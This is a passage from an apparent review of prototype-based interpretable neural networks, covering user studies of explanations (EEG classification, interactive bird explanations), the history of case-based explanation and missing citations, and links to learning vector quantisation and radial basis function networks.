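Barnett later led a study that did test people, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024). The team built a prototype network for EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Hospitals use EEGs to watch critically ill patients for seizures and other patterns that may signal harm. Experts often disagree about these patterns, and two raters gave the same label only 52 per cent of the time.

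The network classifies a 50-second EEG sample as a seizure, one of four other harmful patterns, or "other". It compares whole samples, as Li and colleagues' network did, but projection makes each of its prototypes equal to the encoding of a real sample. Thirty of the 45 prototypes represent one class each. The other 15 each represent a pair of classes, because many recordings fall between two patterns.

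Its average AUC was 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the ordinary network whose weights it started from. The improvement may come from using more of the recording rather than from the prototypes, because SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second samples and the new network combines five of them.

Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. Some had help in the first round and others in the second. Average accuracy was 47 per cent without help and 71 per cent with it. All eight improved with help, by between 11 and 39 percentage points, but they took 32 seconds per decision, compared with 25 without it.

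This effect is much larger than in the studies of birds and dogs, but the study doesn't show that the explanation caused it. The screen with help showed a similar EEG prototype next to a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes, and no group saw either one alone. A participant could have improved just by choosing the class with the tallest bar.

Several details suggest that much of the benefit came from the probabilities. One participant wrote that they were useful, while another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. The participants also agreed with each other more often when they had help (62 per cent of the time, up from 47), as one would expect if they were all following the same chart. The prototypes may still have helped people decide when to trust the chart. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third condition with the prediction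 but no prototype, like the confidence-only group in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

According to Duke University's announcement, published by Medical Xpress as *AI helps medical professional* (2024), the participants also did better than people who used a similar black box in a previous study. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because the people, recordings and screens may have differed between the studies. Experts also largely agreed on the study's samples, so the results may not carry over to the ambiguous recordings for which doctors most need help.

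### Letting users explore an explanation

A user who can't interpret a matching crop might do better if the display let them ask questions. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 people who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. They mocked up heatmaps, prototypes and lists of concepts (such as "red wing") with importance scores, each in one fixed and three interactive versions.

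The first interactive version had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation by importance, so a user could start with the strongest prototype and add others. The second named the nearest part of the bird when the user pointed at a prototype or heatmap. The third let users edit the photograph, for instance changing a red wing to blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

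Participants liked the version with names best overall, significantly more than the fixed one. Twelve of the 24 said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. The editable version had six features with two options each, which gave 64 possible photographs. Half the participants found it overwhelming, but 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Participants usually changed one feature at a time and undid the change before trying another, as in a controlled experiment.

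These results concern what people liked. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions, and the study did not measure whether they became better at spotting errors. Since the explanations were mock-ups, they could not reveal a real network's faults. Naming a matched region "wing" would make a ProtoPNet explanation easier to read, but the network may have matched the crops because of image compression, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, and the name would make this even harder to notice.

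Editing a photograph may reveal more, because a real network would have to recalculate its prediction. If the user changed the wing and the prediction stayed the same, they would have reason to doubt that the wing mattered. But Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believe.

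## The 2019 literature survey and the missing citations

Researchers were explaining neural networks with past cases, and testing such explanations on people, years before Li and colleagues built cases into a network. In their 2019 survey of this history, Keane and Kenny found that separate groups had worked on closely related ideas for 20 years, often without citing one another. They wrote that the newer papers by Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also "fail to cite much previous work done".

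A missing citation does the most harm when the older work would have changed a design, a comparison or a claim to be first.

### How Keane and Kenny searched

Keane and Kenny searched the literature for twin-systems, in which a separate case-retrieval module explains a network's predictions. They ran four keyword searches on Google Scholar between January and March 2019. In a fifth search, they went through the papers that cited eight key articles.

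| Search | Results checked | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| "hybrid systems for explanation", "survey", "review" | 200 | 12 |
| "hybrid", "CBR", "explain", "explanation" | 250 | 211 |
| "ANN", "CBR", "explanation" | 100 | 79 |
| "NN", "Neural Network", "CBR", "explanation" | 200 | 57 |
| Papers citing eight key articles | 352 | 20 |
| Total | 1,102 | 379 |

They judged each result by its title and abstract, looked for passages on explanation in the 379 papers they kept, and read 90 in full. Of these, 34 described twin-systems, but they covered only 21 different systems because some groups had published several papers on the same one. In most of the other 56 papers, the network supplied features or weights to a case-based module that made the predictions itself.

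Keane and Kenny consider their search fairly complete because the same papers kept turning up. They even found two papers on predicting heart disease, with almost the same title and no author in common, that appeared to be a case of plagiarism. But three of the four keyword searches required the term "CBR", so they could easily have missed papers about prototypes or nearest neighbours that never used it.

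### Korea and the United States, 1999

Two papers at a 1989 workshop combined neural networks with case-based reasoning. The first true twin-systems appeared ten years later, from two groups at about the same time.

At KAIST, a research university in South Korea, Shin and Park paired a neural network with case retrieval. As in later twin-systems, the network made predictions and the retrieved cases were used to explain them. They started with data on semiconductor production and went on to standard datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers. They also compared four ways of deriving feature weights from the network, including the sensitivity measure that Kenny and Keane tested again in 2019. Sensitivity and a measure called activity seemed to work best, although the results varied between datasets.

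Later, with other colleagues, they found that calculating weights separately for each query worked markedly better than using one set for the whole dataset. But they had trained a network specifically to produce those weights, and it made no predictions. The method therefore could not explain an existing classifier, and Keane and Kenny do not count it as a twin-system.

The other group was Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles, who compared pneumonia patients by their hidden-layer activations. This is the closest early method to a prototype network, because it measures similarity in the features that the network has learned. They discussed how such cases might be used but reported no detailed results or user tests. Few researchers followed them, perhaps because hidden activations seem less transparent than input features such as a patient's age.

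### Ireland in the 2000s

The third group worked mainly at University College Dublin. Its best-known method, by Nugent and Cunningham, takes its retrieval weights from a local linear model. They tried it on data about drinking and blood alcohol.

The Irish group also questioned whether the nearest case is always the best explanation. Suppose a network predicts that a man who drank eight units of alcohol is over the legal limit for driving. Two similar men in past cases drank nine and seven units, and both were over the limit. Their cases are equally close to the query, but the seven-unit case supports the prediction better because that man was over the limit after drinking less. The group called this an *a fortiori* case, meaning one that lies between the query and the point where the prediction would change.

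In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey tested cases as explanations with 37 people. The participants saw predictions of blood alcohol levels with no explanation, with a past case or with a rule, and judged how convincing each was. Gates and Leake describe it in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* as the first such study they know of. According to Keane and Kenny, it showed that retrieved cases have some explanatory value. However, the cases explained a case-based system's conclusions, so the study didn't test whether cases can faithfully explain a neural network.

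A later study from the same group looked at decisions to admit patients to hospital or discharge them. In one part, 106 experts judged the explanatory case and rated their confidence in the system. In another, 14 experts compared the nearest case with one the program had selected as a better explanation.

### Who did not cite whom

Keane and Kenny report the following omissions.

| Later work | Earlier work that its authors did not cite |
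|---|---|
| The Irish group's papers, 2003 to 2009 | The Korean twin-systems |
| Peng and Zhuang's weighting method for a twin-system, 2007 | The Korean twin-systems |
| LIME, 2016 | Nugent and Cunningham's local linear models |
| Reviews from 2017 and 2018 that stress the difference between global and local explanations | The Korean tests of global and local weights |

The LIME paper's omission of the Irish work is the most striking, because LIME became one of the most widely used post-hoc methods. LIME varies an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, much as Nugent and Cunningham had done 11 years earlier. It shows the user the linear model's coefficients as the explanation, whereas Nugent and Cunningham used them to choose a past case to show. The Irish work could be found, since Olsson and colleagues cited it in 2014.

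In their sentence about LIME, Keane and Kenny refer to a paper that LIME failed to cite, but they mistakenly give the reference number of the LIME paper itself. The context makes it fairly clear that they mean Nugent and Cunningham's paper.

By 2019, Google Scholar listed 269 citations for nine older Korean papers and 236 for five older Irish ones, although many of those citations were for other matters, such as the application or the user tests. Caruana and colleagues' paper had only 33, yet reviews of explainable deep learning regularly named it as the source of case-based explanation and left out the Korean papers, which included far more experiments.

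Losing track of work like this delays research. Kenny and Keane did not compare the Korean group's sensitivity measure with local linear weights until 2019, although anyone who knew both lines of research could have done so a decade earlier.

### The reference lists of the two network papers

Li and colleagues list 31 references. They call prototype classification "a classical form of case-based reasoning" and cite Janet Kolodner's 1992 introduction to the field. They also cite three papers on other prototype methods. Another reference is the 2014 Bayesian Case Model, a statistical model that groups data into clusters and describes each cluster by a real example and its most important features.

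The published version of Chen and colleagues' paper has 57 references. It cites a 2005 review of medical case-based reasoning for the point that radiologists compare suspected tumours with typical ones. It also cites the Bayesian Case Model, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, and several "bag of visual words" methods, which recognise an image by matching its patches to a learned set of typical patches.

Neither reference list includes any of the Korean or Irish papers, or the one by Caruana and colleagues, so the criticism is correct about those three groups. The designers of these networks knew about case-based reasoning but drew on little of its research. The only work on case-based reasoning that both papers cite is the Bayesian Case Model, and Cynthia Rudin co-wrote all three.

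Peer review did not correct this. None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper asked about earlier case-based explanations. One wrote that the "references are sufficient". Two reviewers wanted a fuller comparison with other interpretable networks, especially attention models.

Keane and Kenny's criticism is a single remark in parentheses that neither counts the missing papers nor names them. They cite the 2018 preprint of Chen and colleagues' paper, whose reference list may have differed from the published one. They also work at University College Dublin, like most of the Irish group, and use the survey to promote their own approach, twin-systems. They therefore have a stake in seeing the neglected papers cited, though readers can check their claim against the reference list.

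The 2019 survey also classifies Li and colleagues' network inconsistently. It correctly excludes the network from the twin-systems in one passage, because the cases are part of the network, but elsewhere groups it with the Bayesian Case Model as a possible "Bayesian-CBR" twin, although nothing in the network is Bayesian.

### The comparison that nobody made

Most of the missing papers are about explaining a network after it has been trained, an approach that Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues were trying to avoid. Both teams argue that built-in explanations are better than post-hoc ones, and supporting that argument requires a comparison with the best post-hoc methods, even though a designer could build either network without having read the missing papers.

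The two papers criticise four post-hoc methods: activation maximisation, deconvolution, heatmaps and looking up the images that most strongly activate a filter. Neither team considers Caruana and colleagues' method of retrieving training cases by their hidden activations.

Retrieving similar photographs with an ordinary network is the closest post-hoc equivalent of a prototype explanation, and both teams could have tried it with the ordinary networks they trained for their accuracy tests. People could have judged the same predictions with photographs retrieved from the ordinary network and with matching crops from ProtoPNet. This would have measured what building in the cases adds for users. The two papers instead compare accuracy and show examples of explanations.

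The older literature would have given them a template for such a study but little evidence about its likely outcome. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers, among all those they examined, that adequately tested whether cases make a model easier to interpret. Gates and Leake reviewed 16 projects on explaining case-based systems and found tests with people in only five. One of these used two experts, and others used 11 or 12 participants. Researchers in case-based reasoning had long regarded cases as a natural form of explanation but had seldom tested that view.

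### The separation cost and learning vector quantisation

The survey also omits work on learning vector quantisation, an older tradition that is more directly relevant to ProtoPNet's design. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in the 1980s. It assigns an input the class of its nearest prototype. In its simplest form, training takes one example at a time and moves the nearest prototype a little towards it if their classes match, or away from it if they don't.

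Sato and Yamada turned this procedure into a cost to minimise in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995). For each training example, let $d^+$ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. They define

$$\mu = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

and minimise the sum of an increasing function of $\mu$ over the training examples. The value of $\mu$ lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative exactly when the nearest prototype has the right class.

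ProtoPNet's cluster cost uses the distance to the nearest right-class prototype, and its separation cost uses the distance to the nearest wrong-class one. Chen and colleagues write that the separation cost "has not been explored by previous works of prototype learning". Their examples of earlier work are Li and colleagues' network and a 2014 bird classifier that used prototypes to align the birds' poses. The claim is true of Li and colleagues' network but too broad for prototype learning in general, because Sato and Yamada had used both distances in the same way 24 years earlier.

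The cost functions are not identical, as the sparrow example from the account of ProtoPNet's training shows. The photograph's best match with a sparrow prototype had a squared distance of 0.01, and its best match with a woodpecker prototype had a squared distance of 0.04, so $\mu$ = −0.03/0.05 = −0.6. If the woodpecker distance were only 0.0025, $\mu$ would be 0.6 and the nearest prototype would belong to the wrong class.

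If training stretches the latent space so that every distance doubles, every squared distance quadruples. Sato and Yamada's $\mu$ stays at −0.6 because it depends only on the ratio of the distances. In ProtoPNet, the photograph's contribution to the cluster cost rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and its contribution to the separation cost falls from −0.04 to −0.16. With equal weights, their sum falls from −0.03 to −0.12, although no patch is any closer to its own prototype relative to the others. This effect is limited in ProtoPNet because its backbone keeps every number in a latent patch between 0 and 1.

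ProtoPNet's designers fix the balance between the two distances in advance by choosing a weight for each cost, whereas in Sato and Yamada's formula the balance depends on the example. When $d^+$ is 0.01 and $d^-$ is 0.04, a small reduction in $d^+$ lowers $\mu$ four times as much as an equal increase in $d^-$.

Other parts of ProtoPNet have no counterpart in the 1995 method. Sato and Yamada compared whole input vectors, whereas ProtoPNet searches 49 latent patches for the best match and trains the backbone that produces them. Their prototypes are free vectors, but ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a real training patch. Their loss function matches their classification rule, which gives an input the class of its nearest prototype. ProtoPNet adds up the evidence from many prototypes, so it still needs the ordinary classification error, and the two distance terms only help to shape the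 latent space. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that Chen and colleagues brought this kind of separation to image parts in a deep network.

Their own reference list contains another partial precedent. Weinberger and Saul (2009) learned a distance measure for nearest-neighbour classification. It pulls neighbours of the same class together and pushes examples of other classes beyond a margin. The method compares training examples with each other and has no learned prototypes.

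The older tradition also offers a simple guarantee against small disturbances, which ProtoPNet lacks. Suppose an input is 1 unit from the nearest right-class prototype and 3 units from the nearest wrong-class one. Moving the input by less than 1 unit cannot change its class, because neither distance can change by more than the input moves. Schlinge and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann on a fast way to certify the robustness of such classifiers. The guarantee does not carry over directly to ProtoPNet because ProtoPNet measures distances after the backbone. There, a tiny change to the pixels can have a large effect, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' altered photographs.

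### Radial basis function networks

Prototype networks also resemble radial basis function networks, another design from the 1980s. Each hidden unit in such a network stores a point, called a centre, and responds according to the input's distance from it. The response is often a Gaussian such as $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance. The network outputs a weighted sum of these responses.

This is close to ProSeNet, the prototype network for reviews and other sequences. ProSeNet uses the same Gaussian response, but applies it to learned features and sets the centres to encoded training sequences.

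ProtoPNet has the same structure except that it keeps only the best match in each photograph and uses a logarithmic function of distance. The choice of function affects what counts as strong evidence.

| Squared distance | Gaussian response | ProtoPNet's similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

The Gaussian response never exceeds 1, so a near-perfect match counts less than three times as much as a match at squared distance 1. In ProtoPNet, it counts nearly seven times as much, and distant prototypes still contribute a little. Li and colleagues' network has a similar structure but uses the squared distance itself as the response.

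Saralajew and colleagues (2025) made the connection explicit in *A robust prototype-based network with interpretable RBF classifier foundations*, where RBF stands for radial basis function. Jia and colleagues included this network in their experiments on birds, where its matches had a stability score of 46.8, compared with 49.2 for their own AMP.

### Reference lists in 2025 and 2026

Four recent papers on part-prototype networks give some idea of whether citation habits have changed. Three introduce new designs, and the fourth, by Schlinge and colleagues, compares older ones.

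| Paper | References | Research on case-based reasoning | Nearest-prototype or RBF classifiers | Li and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlinge and colleagues, 2025 | 67 | 2 | 1 | cited |
| Jia and colleagues, March 2026 | 67 | 0 | 1 | not cited |
| Carretero and colleagues, August 2026 | 52 | 0 | 0 | not cited |
| Lin and Wright, September 2026 | 37 | 0 | 0 | not cited |

The third column counts work from the case-based reasoning field, not prototype networks that their designers call case-based. Schlinge and colleagues cite Kolodner's introduction, a 2005 review of explanation in case-based reasoning, and an older work by Roger Schank on memory. Only they cite a paper on nearest-prototype classifiers by name, while Jia and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on radial basis functions. Three of the four lists include LIME, but none includes Sato and Yamada, Caruana and colleagues,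 the Korean or Irish papers, or Keane and Kenny's survey.

This is a small, hand-picked sample, so it cannot show how common such omissions are. Conference papers also have little room for history, and a paper about redundant prototypes does not need to cite an early twin-system.

Claims about who came first are harder to excuse. Carretero and colleagues write that ProtoPNet "introduced the case-based reasoning paradigm" to interpretable image classification, and Lin and Wright say it "pioneered case-based reasoning". Jia and colleagues trace prototype networks back to ProtoPNet. In a 2025 paper on their own design, Meinert and colleagues cite ProtoPNet as the source of "modern case-based reasoning approaches". Yet Chen and colleagues, who created ProtoPNet, credit Li and colleagues with building case-based reasoning into a neural network, and that network also classified images.

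Carretero and colleagues do cite more widely on other topics. They discuss "proxy" methods, which since 2017 have trained networks using distances to points that represent each class, an idea close to learning vector quantisation. They also describe EPIC and the post-hoc prototypes of Tan and colleagues.
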